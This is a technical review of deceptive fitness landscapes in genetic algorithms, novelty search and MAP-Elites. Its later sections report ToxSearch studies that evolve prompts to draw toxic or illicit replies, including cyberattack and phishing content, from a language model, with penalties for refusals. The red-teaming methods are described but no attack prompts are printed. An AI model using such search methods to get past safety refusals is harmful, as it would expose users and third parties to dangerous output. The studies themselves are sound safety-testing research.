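A drop in the score can also stop a hill climber without much hindering a population. Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, added shallow valleys to a Royal Road function, so a climber had to lose 0.1 points before reaching its next reward. Random-mutation hill climbing got stuck, while the genetic algorithm solved the problem easily. When Belding then allowed the hill climber to accept losses of that size, it beat the genetic algorithm.

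### Tanese's puzzling results

In the early 1990s, some researchers thought deception was the main reason genetic algorithms failed. Das and Whitley (1991) titled their paper *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Results that Reiko Tanese published in 1989 posed a difficulty for this view.

Tanese's functions scored 32-bit strings by adding up 32 terms. In the version she analysed most closely, each term added its weight to the score or subtracted it, depending on whether the number of 1s in a particular set of eight positions was odd or even. Tanese set the terms so that all of them added their weights for one chosen string, and she expected functions whose terms used fewer positions to be easier to optimise.

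The genetic algorithm did badly even on functions with four positions per term. Tanese generated 64 of these and ran each method five times on every function. The genetic algorithm found the best string at least once on three functions, and hill climbing did so on 23. Splitting the population into groups helped, and the most successful arrangement solved 15. With eight positions per term, no method found the best string, but hill climbing still reached higher scores.

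Forrest and Mitchell repeated the eight-position experiments and changed one feature at a time. They made 20 runs of each version, with these results:

| Version | Runs that found the best string | Average best score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 32 bits | 0 | 88.1% |
| Same, without crossover | 0 | 88.4% |
| Same, with each term's positions close together | 0 | 92.3% |
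| Hill climbing, 32 bits | 0 | 95.4% |
| Genetic algorithm, 128 bits | 19 | 99.97% |
| Same, without crossover | 17 | 99.85% |
| Hill climbing, 128 bits | 20 | 100% |

Lengthening the strings from 32 to 128 bits made the problem far easier, even though it multiplied the number of possible strings by 2⁹⁶, because the terms overlapped less. Each of the 32 terms depends on eight positions, so each bit of a 32-bit string belongs to eight terms on average, and flipping it to satisfy one term reverses seven others. In a 128-bit string, each bit belongs to only two terms on average. The population of 32-bit strings found its best candidate after an average of 31 generations, lost its variety and stayed at a local optimum, while the population of 128-bit strings kept improving until about generation 150.

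Crossover made almost no difference, because fixing only some of a term's positions doesn't change the average score. For example, if a term has two positions and gives +2 when the bits match and −2 when they differ, strings with a 1 in the first position average 0, and so do strings with a 0 there. Schemata in the larger functions behave the same way unless they fix every position of at least one term. The parts of the best solution therefore score the same as their rivals, whereas in a trap they score worse.

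Goldberg suggested that "deception or partial deception" caused the poor results. Forrest and Mitchell replied that Tanese's functions cannot be fully deceptive. They proved that for any choice of positions, at least one of the highest-scoring schemata contains a best string. However, several schemata can tie for highest, and some of these may lead away from the best strings. They constructed a small example in which one does, but left open whether Tanese's own functions contain such cases. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition, but the experiments clearly show the effect of overlap.

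The claim that only deceptive problems are challenging is false if "challenging" refers to how genetic algorithms actually perform. The Royal Road functions contain no deception, yet a genetic algorithm can be slow to solve them. It can also easily solve a problem that is only slightly deceptive. *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, by Jones and Forrest, likewise distinguishes easy deceptive problems from difficult non-deceptive ones.

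### Averages that change during a run

In *Deception Considered Harmful*, Grefenstette (1992) criticised using fixed averages to predict the outcome of a run. The averages in the three-bit table give equal weight to every string that matches a schema, but a population rarely contains those strings in equal numbers. Belding points out that the average that affects selection is taken over the strings in the current population, so it changes as the algorithm runs.

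The three-bit problem shows how quickly the comparison can change. Stillwell gives a formula for the average score of a schema after g generations of roulette selection, without crossover or mutation. For a very large population that starts with equal numbers of every string, this is

Σ f(s)^(g+1) / Σ f(s)^g,

where the sums run over the strings s that match the schema.

| Generation | Average of `0**` | Average of `1**` |
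|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 25.8 | 27.1 |

By the second generation, 82% of the strings in `1**` are copies of 111, and the comparison has reversed. Under selection alone, 111 will eventually take over the population because it scores highest.

Crossover reverses the result. If every pair of parents exchanges bits at one random cut, the share of 111 falls from 12.5% to 10.4% after one generation and 6.0% after two, while the share of 000 rises from 12.5% to 34% over the two generations. Crossing 111 with 000 breaks up both, but strings such as 000 and 001 can cross with each other and still produce high-scoring children. The string with the better fixed averages therefore wins with crossover, but the averages don't show how.

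*Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* suggests comparing a schema's ordinary fitness with its effective fitness, which also reflects the copies that crossover destroys and rebuilds. In the first generation of this example, 111 has an ordinary fitness of 30 but an effective fitness of only 12.5, below the population average of 15. For 000, the two figures are almost the same, 28 and 27.7. This comparison describes what the algorithm does to a string better than the fixed averages do, but it depends on the current population as well as the problem.

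*An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) argues that critics often attack a stronger, static version of the building-block hypothesis, and that this has led to some unjust criticism of schema theory as a whole. The ordinary version is only the claim that good genetic algorithms combine building blocks to form better solutions. This is hard to refute, partly because it is vague and doesn't predict which problems a genetic algorithm will solve. Goldberg's own analysis was not wholly static either, since *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* accounts for the expected damage to schemata from crossover and mutation.

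Goldberg accepted that other things can also mislead a search. In *Genetic Algorithms and the Variance of Fitness*, he and Rudnick studied how much scores vary among strings that match the same schema. A small population may contain only a few unrepresentative examples of these strings, so the algorithm can converge on the wrong solution even when the schemas' true average scores favour the right one.

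Another reply is that deceptive problems are useful as tests. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, say that studying them has helped researchers understand what makes problems hard for genetic algorithms and how to modify the algorithms. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* argues that an algorithm that can solve a problem designed to defeat it can also solve others that are equally hard or easier. This is reasonable for problems that are hard in the same way. For example, GOMEA solves joined traps by copying separate blocks, but Tanese's 32-bit functions have no separate blocks to copy because their terms overlap.

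*Gray Box Optimization for Mk Landscapes (NK Landscapes and MAX-kSAT)* offers a more precise defence. It considers problems made of many small functions, each depending on only a few bits, and proves that an algorithm can solve the non-deceptive ones efficiently by calculating schema averages. That algorithm needs access to each small function separately, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm receives only the total score and has to estimate the averages from its population. The result supports a link between deception and difficulty when a problem's structure is known, but it doesn't mean that every non-deceptive problem is easy for a genetic algorithm.

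### Telling a deceptive landscape from a hard one

A stalled search on a real problem could have met any of these difficulties. Before researchers can call the landscape deceptive or the convergence premature, they need to know of a better solution that the search missed. They might find one by using a different method or by exhaustively searching a small version of the problem.

They also need to show that parts of the better solution score worse than the alternatives in the populations the algorithm produces. In Tanese's functions the parts score no better, so the score neither guides the search nor misleads it. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the score gives no information about a bit, the population should settle on the right value about as often as it would if parents were chosen without regard to score. If the score is deceptive, the population should settle on the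 right value less often.

Researchers also need to rule out a lack of variety. A larger population loses less variety by chance, but in the three-bit problem with regular crossover, 000 wins even when the calculation assumes a very large population. If the search still fails after researchers increase the population and take steps to preserve variety, a misleading score becomes a more likely explanation. Overlapping terms could also be the cause, so it helps to change one feature of the problem at a time, as Forrest and Mitchell did.

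Any conclusion applies only to the encoding and operators used. In *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, Liepins and Vose (1991) showed that a change of representation can make a fully deceptive problem fully easy. In the three-bit problem, every schema comparison favours 111 if the solution that scores 30 keeps that code and those that score 28, 26, 22 and 14 get the codes 110, 101, 011 and 100. But choosing these codes requires already knowing the scores, and Forrest and Mitchell note that finding such a change is usually impractical.

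In Goldberg's problem, a search that stops at 000 still gets 28 points out of a possible 30. Forrest and Mitchell question whether a problem should be called deceptive when the difference is too small to matter in practice. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose of the search. A score 7% below the best may be good enough for an engineering design, but a search meant to find every peak has missed one of the two if it finds only 000.

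For red-teaming, the better solution might be a failure that human testers found and an evolutionary search missed. Researchers could write prompts that use only part of the human testers' approach and score the replies with the judge the search used. If these prompts consistently scored below otherwise similar prompts that used none of the approach, that would be evidence of deception. If they scored about the same, the search was more likely on a plateau.

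## The deceptive maze: searching for novelty instead of the goal

Researchers build trap functions to mislead a search, but a score that looks sensible can also mislead one. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) had simulated robots try to reach the exit of a maze and scored each robot by how close it came. Some dead ends lay near the exit, so a robot that drove into one could score better than a robot partway along the correct route.

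### The maze experiment

A small neural network steers the robot. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, four more show roughly where the exit lies, and the network's two outputs turn the robot and drive it forward or back. A genetic algorithm called NEAT evolves the candidate networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. A robot's fitness is b − d, where d is its distance from the exit when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. A robot that stops within five units of the exit has solved the maze.

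Lehman and Stanley designed a medium maze and a hard one, in which the search has to pass through areas with much lower scores before reaching the exit. They ran NEAT 40 times on each maze with three ways of scoring the robots and kept all other settings the same. Each run had a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations.

| Score used to select parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
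|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random number | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

On the medium maze, selecting for closeness took an average of 56,334 evaluations and selecting for novelty took 18,274. On the hard maze, closeness did no better than a random score. (A later passage in the paper gives its successes as four rather than three, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

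Selecting on a deceptive score should do worse than selecting at random, but random selection succeeded so rarely on the hard maze that 40 runs were too few to show a difference. The robots' final positions are better evidence of deception, because they clustered around the dead ends when the score was closeness to the goal.

Premature convergence is a less complete explanation, because NEAT already protects variety by grouping similar networks into species and using fitness sharing. But it measures similarity by network structure, and networks with different structures can drive into the same dead end.

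Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable time. This is much broader than Goldberg's definition and would include problems, such as Tanese's functions, that are hard for other reasons. The hard maze is also deceptive in Goldberg's sense, because the scores near a dead end lead away from the correct route.

### Scoring by novelty

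Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards a robot for behaving differently from earlier robots. Lehman and Stanley defined behaviour as the place where the robot ends up. The novelty of a robot x is its mean distance to the k nearest behaviours seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest behaviour, μ₂ the second nearest and so on. They set k to 15 and used squared distances. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. Without the archive, a population could leave one part of the maze, move to another and then earn a reward for going back.

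Suppose k is 3, distances are not squared and b is 300. One robot stops in a dead end 20 units from the exit, and the nearest earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 4 units from that spot. Its fitness is 280 and its novelty is 3. Another robot stops in a side corridor 150 units from the exit, where the nearest earlier robots are 40, 50 and 60 units away. Its fitness is 150 and its novelty is 50. A search that selects for closeness to the exit would choose the first robot, while one that selects for novelty would choose the second.

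The dead end's novelty score therefore falls as robots accumulate there. Robots that reach an empty corridor become parents, and some of their offspring get a little further along it. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate solutions stepping stones because they lead to the goal, even though they may have low fitness themselves. Novelty search doesn't identify which behaviours are stepping stones, so it keeps exploring from anything new.

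Searching for novelty is more efficient than trying every possible network, because many networks end in the same place in the maze and count as one behaviour. NEAT also tends to produce simple behaviours before complicated ones, since its networks start small.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search had a smaller advantage on a second task, teaching a two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, it produced robots that walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when robots were scored on distance travelled. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall a long way forward, while novelty search soon stops rewarding falls because they are no longer new.

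Later tests also support the maze result. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), selection for closeness to the goal solved the maze in none of 100 runs, while novelty search solved it in 48. A related method that rewards behaviour for differing from a prediction solved it in 67.

### When novelty stops helping

The walls of the maze limit how many new places a robot can reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, likewise found that novelty alone had no advantage over fitness on a task with a much larger space of solutions. They also examined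 searches that select for fitness but use novelty to maintain variety. Novelty also did not predict success in experiments that used language models as mutators.

The space of prompts is like the maze without outer walls, because a search can always produce another odd sentence unlike any earlier prompt. Most of these sentences would reveal nothing about the target model.

Describing behaviour in more detail also enlarges the space, but this did less harm in the maze. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, which gave 400 numbers to compare, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. This is surprising because, as *BR-NS* (2021) explains, the nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost equally far away when there are many dimensions, which makes distance a poor measure of novelty. Novelty search may have avoided this problem in the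 maze because the robot can't jump from place to place, so its 200 positions depend heavily on each other and vary in far fewer than 400 independent ways.

A cruder description of where robots finished also did little harm, as long as it still distinguished distant places. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, novelty search took about three times as long, but it still did far better than selection for closeness to the goal.

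When they then described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and a robot on the correct route may be equally far from the exit, so the second doesn't count as novel if the first reached that distance earlier. The measure has to distinguish stepping stones from dead ends, and in this experiment that distinction mattered more than the measure's level of detail.

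### Keeping the best solution of each kind

Another weakness of novelty search is that it doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. Quality-diversity search therefore looks for solutions that are both good and different from each other. One way to do this is to add a novelty score to the fitness, which *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) does to help a search escape deceptive local optima. Another is to let each candidate compete only with candidates that behave similarly.

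MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, takes the second approach. The user first chooses a fitness function and one or more features, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates, measure their fitness and features, and place each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fittest.
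2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and features to find its cell.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the evaluations run out.

Goldberg's three-bit problem shows why this helps. The path from 000 to the best string, 111, passes through strings with two 1s, which all score 0. In this example, the feature is the number of 1s, which gives four cells, and the search starts with 010.

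| Parent | New string | Score | Cell (number of 1s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 010 | 22 | 1 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 010 | 000 | 28 | 0 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 000 | 001 | 26 | 1 | Replaces 010 |
| 001 | 011 | 0 | 2 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 000 | 100 | 14 | 1 | Discarded, since 001 scores 26 |
| 011 | 111 | 30 | 3 | Stored in an empty cell |

An algorithm that selects only for fitness would probably discard 011 immediately. MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell is empty, and one more change produces the best string, 111. If each step flips one random bit, reaching 111 from 000 takes an average of 13 evaluations. Trying all eight possible strings would take fewer, but for longer strings MAP-Elites has an advantage that grows quickly with length.

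In a single trap of 100 bits, the score falls with each added 1, except that the string of all 1s scores highest. Starting from all 0s, MAP-Elites with one cell for each number of 1s needs an average of about 42,000 single-bit changes to find the best string. A hill climber with a mutation rate of 1/100 would have to flip all 100 bits at once, which takes about 10²⁰⁰ attempts. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) proves that, for any function that depends only on the number of 1s in a string of n bits, the expected time for MAP-Elites with these cells to find the best string grows no faster than n² log n.

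Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, found a similar advantage on less artificial problems. They compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that used the same population size and mutations but made each new candidate compete with the whole population. One problem was set cover, in which each available set has a weight and the aim is to cover all m elements of a collection with the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites gets within a factor of ln m + 1 of the lowest possible weight in polynomial time. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential time even to get within a factor of 2^(m+1)/m. With 20 elements, the two factors are about 4 and 105,000.

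In Mouret and Clune's own experiments, the best solution sometimes improved as well. On a pattern-recognition task, MAP-Elites found better neural networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm over 20 runs each. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four networks and found that the lineages had passed through distant parts of the grid, as the idea of stepping stones would predict. When they evolved soft-bodied robots for speed, the best robots were not significantly faster, but MAP-Elites filled far more cells, with robots ranging from quick, flexible ones to slow ones with heavy shells. They called these data preliminary, and each method had finished only five to eight runs on the robot task.

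Filling a grid also spreads the evaluations thinly. In the robot experiment, the ordinary algorithms explored few cells, but found better solutions in them than MAP-Elites typically found in the cells it filled. That grid had 16,384 cells, so a red-teaming run limited to 2,000 evaluations could fill at most 12% of it and would need a much coarser one.

### Choosing which differences count

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both depend on which features someone chooses. Bossek and Sudholt point out that their result for traps fails if 0 and 1 swap meanings at some positions. If they swap at half the positions in the 100-bit trap, the best string and the misleading one both have 50 1s and belong in the same cell. Once every cell holds its highest-scoring string other than the best one, all the stored strings are at least 50 changes away from the best string. The grid still holds varied strings,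 but they no longer form a path to the solution.

Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, measured the effect of this choice on a newer robot maze. They ran each method 20 times with a million evaluations per run. A plain genetic algorithm typically stayed stuck, while MAP-Elites reached the goal, but only with suitable features:

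| Features | Evaluations needed by MAP-Elites |
|---|---|
| Robot's final position | About 200,000 |
| Average readings from its laser distance sensors | About 900,000 |
| How often its bumpers touched something | Ineffective within 1,000,000 |

A robot's final position works well as the measure of behaviour because the task is to reach a position. Counting collisions with walls would work less well, since robots that hit walls equally often may be anywhere in the maze. Whoever chooses final position already knows something about what a solution will look like. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues more generally that the variety that novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of the person who defines behaviour.

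A grid can't practically include every feature that might matter. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze task that records 30 positions, or 60 coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into two intervals would create more than 10¹⁸ cells, many of them impossible to reach. The paper's alternative drops the grid and rewards candidates that outperform their neighbours or differ from better ones, but it still needs a list of features to measure those differences.

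Some researchers try to automate the choice of features. *AutoQD* (2025), which calls reliance on hand-made features a "fundamental limitation", generates them from the candidates' behaviour. Coiffard and colleagues tested AURORA, which trains a neural network to compress each robot's movements and sensor readings into a few features. AURORA needed about 1.5 times as many evaluations to solve their maze as MAP-Elites did using the robots' final positions. However, the network is trained on early robots that mostly get stuck in similar places, so the learned features may fail to distinguish new kinds of behaviour from old ones. One of their remedies is to delete about 95% of the population at regular intervals, so that later robots have more influence.

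*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) instead uses a language model to write the function that describes behaviour. A person doesn't have to design the features, but the model's choice may also leave out the difference that matters.

The same choice arises in red-teaming. Rainbow Teaming, for example, uses a grid of attack types. If a grid sorts prompts only by topic, two prompts that use different techniques on the same topic fall into the same cell. The algorithm then discards the lower-scoring one, even if a few more changes to it would have exposed a worse failure.

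## Evolving prompts for toxic replies, with and without species

Shelar and Desell have tried a method that, unlike MAP-Elites, doesn't need someone to choose the features before the search begins. It compares prompts as the search produces them and sorts similar ones into species, much as NEAT groups similar networks. Their four ToxSearch studies appeared between November 2025 and November 2026 and all use the same small target, Llama 3.1 8B, so they show fairly directly how species affect a population of prompts.

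### A population that settled on one topic

Even the version without species includes a remedy for premature convergence. Shelar and Desell report that early versions of ToxSearch used a fixed-size population, which quickly converged on a single topic and found no toxic replies. They give no figures for these runs, but the process resembles a takeover by one topic rather than by one candidate.

The remedy was to let the population grow. After each generation, the algorithm makes every prompt that scores at least 70% of the best score so far an elite, and removes every prompt that scores 3% of it or less. If the best score is 0.47, a prompt needs about 0.33 to be an elite. Prompts on one topic that score 0.35 therefore remain elites, however many prompts on another topic score 0.45. But the algorithm draws elite parents at random, so a topic with 90% of the elites still supplies about 90%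 of those parents.

Normally the algorithm picks one elite and one other parent. If the best score has not risen for five generations, it picks one elite and two others, and if the average score is falling, it picks two elites and one other. It applies ten kinds of edit to each parent and two kinds of merger to each pair, so two parents can produce 22 new prompts and three can produce 36.

Most of these children do not improve on their parents. Over ten runs, the average child scored 0.06 to 0.18 below its parents, depending on which of the 12 kinds of edit or merger produced it. The edits probably don't cause all of that drop, since even an exact copy of a prompt that became an elite through one lucky reply would tend to score lower.

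### Scoring a refusal

The Perspective API, the judge in the first three studies, defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A courteous reply containing dangerous instructions may score close to zero.

A target can also refuse to answer. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, introduced a rule that multiplies the score of a refusal by 0.85. Their program recognises refusals by looking for stock phrases in short replies. By November 2026, it counted a reply as a refusal only if the reply had one to four sentences, ended in a full stop or question mark, and matched one of 78 patterns.

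The penalty is mild because a target that refuses a prompt once may answer it another time. A refusal that scores 0.40, perhaps because it repeats an insult from the question, falls to 0.34 and may still become a parent. Since every refusal loses the same fraction of its score, the penalty doesn't change how refusals rank against each other.

Lowering the scores of refusals can change how they rank against answers. A refusal that scores 0.10 falls to 0.085, below a harmless answer that scores 0.09. Suppose that rewording the refused prompt would have produced a toxic reply, and rewording the other would not. Selecting by score would then favour the wrong parent, which is deception on a small scale. Shelar and Desell didn't test whether this happens. Polite refusals also tend to receive similar low scores whether or not the prompt came close to succeeding, so the scores may give little guidance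 to a search among refused prompts.

### Sorting prompts into species

The January 2026 version, ToxSearch-S, groups prompts into species by leader-follower clustering. The leader of a species is its highest-scoring prompt. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance between them is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where a new species can form once the reserve holds at least five similar prompts.

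The distance between two prompts is

0.7 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.3 × r.

Here c is the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers that represent the prompts' meaning. The term r is the difference between the target's two replies across eight Perspective scores, such as insult and threat, and is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Each species in ToxSearch-S holds at most 25 prompts, and when it overflows the algorithm removes the lowest-scoring ones. Prompts compete for places only within their own species, and the algorithm does not lower scores in crowded groups as fitness sharing would. Variants of one successful prompt can therefore fill 25 places but cannot push out another species. The algorithm also merges species whose leaders are less than 0.25 apart. If a species has supplied parents for seven generations without improving, the algorithm freezes it and takes parents from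 elsewhere.

The formula includes the replies so that species differ in what the target does as well as in what the prompts ask, but at the start of a run the replies make almost no difference. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, measured both parts for all pairs of the 100 starting questions and found medians of 0.434 for the prompts and 0.022 for the replies. After weighting, the prompts contribute about 0.304 and the replies about 0.007, so the first species are almost entirely groups of similar questions. The replies can matter more later, once some become toxic.

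### The first comparison

The January study ran ToxSearch five times with species and five times without, for 50 generations each, from the same 100 questions.

| Toxicity of the prompts found | Without species | With species |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in any run | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Median of the ten highest scores | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 95th percentile | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Species made no difference to the scores of moderately toxic prompts, but the most toxic prompts scored much higher with species than without. The highest score in any run is weak evidence on its own because it depends on one reply in each condition. The ten highest scores are somewhat better evidence. The paper also gives two conflicting maximum scores for the search with species, 1.0 and 0.73.

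To measure coverage, Shelar and Desell used software that sorts prompts into topics. They counted the topics and also calculated an effective number of topics,

N₁ = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of prompts on each topic. Four topics with a quarter of the prompts each give an N₁ of 4. If one topic has 97% and the other three have 1% each, N₁ is only about 1.2. The search with species came out higher on both counts.

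The two searches kept different prompts, which weakens that result. The pool for the search with species included the reserve, which holds prompts that fit no species. The reserve supplied 928 of the 2,356 prompts in the five runs. The search without species had no reserve. Adding outliers to a pool tends to raise the number of topics, regardless of how well the search performed. Shelar and Desell mention this difference and say that comparisons with matched budgets are still needed.

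### Equal budgets

The June 2026 study provided one. It gave ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus about 1,000 evaluations each and ran each method seven times. RainbowPlus stores prompts in a grid of risk categories and attack styles. The target, the judge and the starting questions were again the same.

This time the search with species had the lowest median peak and RainbowPlus the highest. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the large advantage from January had disappeared. The January runs may have benefited from scoring more prompts in 50 generations, or five runs may have been too few to give a reliable result.

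Species also slowed the search. Shelar and Desell added up the best score so far at every evaluation, so a run that finds toxic replies early gets a higher total. Pairing each of the seven runs without species with each of the seven runs with them gives 49 pairs. The run without species had the higher total in about 42 of these, a significant difference. Shelar and Desell describe the slower rise as lower "cumulative search pressure", but it is a disadvantage for a developer who wants to find failures quickly.

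The diversity comparison used the 50 most toxic distinct prompts from each run. In every pair of runs, RainbowPlus's prompts were further apart in meaning than those of ToxSearch or ToxSearch-S. ToxSearch-S produced significantly more separate clusters than RainbowPlus, so its prompts formed many tight groups while RainbowPlus's were more scattered. Adding species to ToxSearch gave no reliable advantage on either measure.

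The small budget may be part of the reason. The starting questions use 100 of the 1,000 evaluations, and the median run ended with 19 species, which leaves about 47 new prompts per species even if none go to the reserve. Shelar and Desell say the runs probably covered only the early to middle part of a search and that many species had not matured. They also suggest that RainbowPlus can rewrite whole sentences where ToxSearch-S usually makes gradual changes, which would spread RainbowPlus's prompts further in a short run.

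The same study ran ToxSearch-S on several processors at once. With four workers, the median time for a run fell from about 12.8 hours to 4.0. The median number of species rose from 19 to 40, probably because the program added new prompts in a different order. Peak toxicity didn't reliably change, even with twice as many species.

Different runs also found different failures. The ten species with the highest peaks across all 21 runs of ToxSearch-S had little overlap in theme. A developer who relied on one run would probably have missed most of these failures. Repeating the search may therefore improve coverage even if dividing a run into species does not.

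### Two measures of similarity and two ways of grouping

Species can only protect different kinds of prompt if the algorithm can distinguish them. Shelar and Desell tested this in November 2026 by combining two measures of similarity with two ways of forming species. Both measures compare only the text of the prompts, not the replies.

One measure is the embedding distance, (1 − c)/2. The other uses a model trained to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The model compares the prompts in both directions, and the distance is 1 minus the average probability of entailment, so two prompts are close only if each appears to entail the other. If one prompt asks for a special case of what another asks, for example, the model might give 0.95 in one direction and 0.15 in the other, for a distance of 0.45.

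The two ways of grouping prompts were leader-follower clustering and density-based clustering, which links prompts within a set distance of each other and puts every connected chain into one species. For example, 11 prompts might lie in a line, each 0.08 from the next, with a limit of 0.10. If the middle prompt is the leader, leader-follower clustering gives it a species of three. Density-based clustering can put all 11 in one species, although the two ends are 0.80 apart.

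The algorithm can reduce accidental links by requiring a prompt to have several neighbours before it can extend a chain. Shelar and Desell required two prompts within the limit when they used embeddings and five when they used entailment, counting the prompt itself in both cases.

Before running new searches, they tried the four combinations on 3,139 prompts from earlier runs, with a limit of 0.10. They then checked how many members of each species were on a different topic from the rest.

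| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Prompts left out | Largest species' share of the rest | Off-topic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader-follower | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Density | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment | Leader-follower | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment | Density | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

Density-based clustering with an entailment measure put nearly every prompt it grouped into one species with mixed topics. The entailment model sometimes placed prompts on different topics close together, and density-based clustering joined the topics through chains of these prompts. Leader-follower clustering used the same measure but did not form such chains.

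The number of links doesn't explain the difference. With thresholds of 0.10 for embeddings and 0.30 for entailment, each measure linked slightly less than 0.5% of all pairs, but the largest density-based species held 14% of the grouped prompts with embeddings and 96% with entailment.

### High scores from a collapsed population

Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, along with plain ToxSearch, which has no species. Every run started from the same 50 prompts and stopped after 2,000 evaluations. Fitness was now the illicit content score from OpenAI's moderation model, so these results can't be compared directly with the earlier toxicity scores.

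They calculated the average score of the 50 best prompts in each run and took the median over the ten runs.

| Similarity | Grouping | Median top-50 score | Median number of species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader-follower | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embedding | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Entailment | Leader-follower | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Entailment | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
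| No species | No species | 0.60 | | |

The search with a median of two species tied for the highest score, and the search with a median of 89 came third. In four of the ten runs that used entailment and density-based clustering, all the grouped prompts belonged to a single species.

The ranking is uncertain. With embeddings, density-based clustering had an estimated advantage of 0.050 over leader-follower clustering, with a 95% interval from −0.113 to 0.215. With entailment, the advantage was 0.156, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.315. Both intervals include zero. Shelar and Desell give no interval for the difference between any search with species and plain ToxSearch, and the lowest-scoring of the four searches with species was only 0.03 above plain ToxSearch.

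The results also don't isolate the effect of grouping. Leader-follower clustering moved about a fifth of all prompts into an archive and never used them as parents, while density-based clustering had no archive. Any real advantage of density-based clustering could therefore come from keeping more prompts available as parents.

The way the algorithm chose parents may also explain how a search with hardly any species did so well. In its normal mode, it picks one group at random and takes two parents from it, and the prompts that fit no species count as one group. These unassigned prompts would supply half the parents if there were a single species, compared with about one in 90 if there were 89 active species. If the single large species stopped improving and froze, they would supply all of them. The search could therefore still develop prompts outside the main species.

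Many of its best prompts were unassigned. Across the ten runs, 70 unassigned prompts scored between 0.9 and 1.0. They covered seven topics, and 34 came from one starting prompt about attacks on databases. When Shelar and Desell inspected one run, they found paraphrases of that prompt and of another about phishing.

The search with embeddings and density-based clustering reached the same median score with a much wider range of prompts. It had 21 species with a best score of 0.9 or more, covering 20 topics. These counts somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a species counts once however many variants it contains, while every unassigned prompt counts separately. But a breakdown by share of prompts also showed the collapsed search concentrating on cyber abuse and fraud. Even the wider search found only a few serious failures per run, with a median of three species that had a best score of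 0.8 or more.

### Premature convergence or lost coverage

The population was still quite varied after it collapsed to two species, although its best prompts were not. A species is any group of prompts that the clustering method puts together, and here it grouped prompts on different topics, so the collapse alone doesn't show a loss of variety. The average embedding distance between prompts in the large species was 0.240, compared with 0.090 in the species formed from embeddings by density-based clustering. The median distance between the unrelated starting questions in the June study was 0.434.

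The 50 best prompts became more alike in every configuration, with or without species, and neither way of grouping consistently slowed this. Some loss of variety was unavoidable. After the first 50 evaluations, the 50 best prompts are the 50 starting prompts, which come from four datasets and cover many subjects. Any search that improves on some of them faster than others will replace this varied set with a narrower one.

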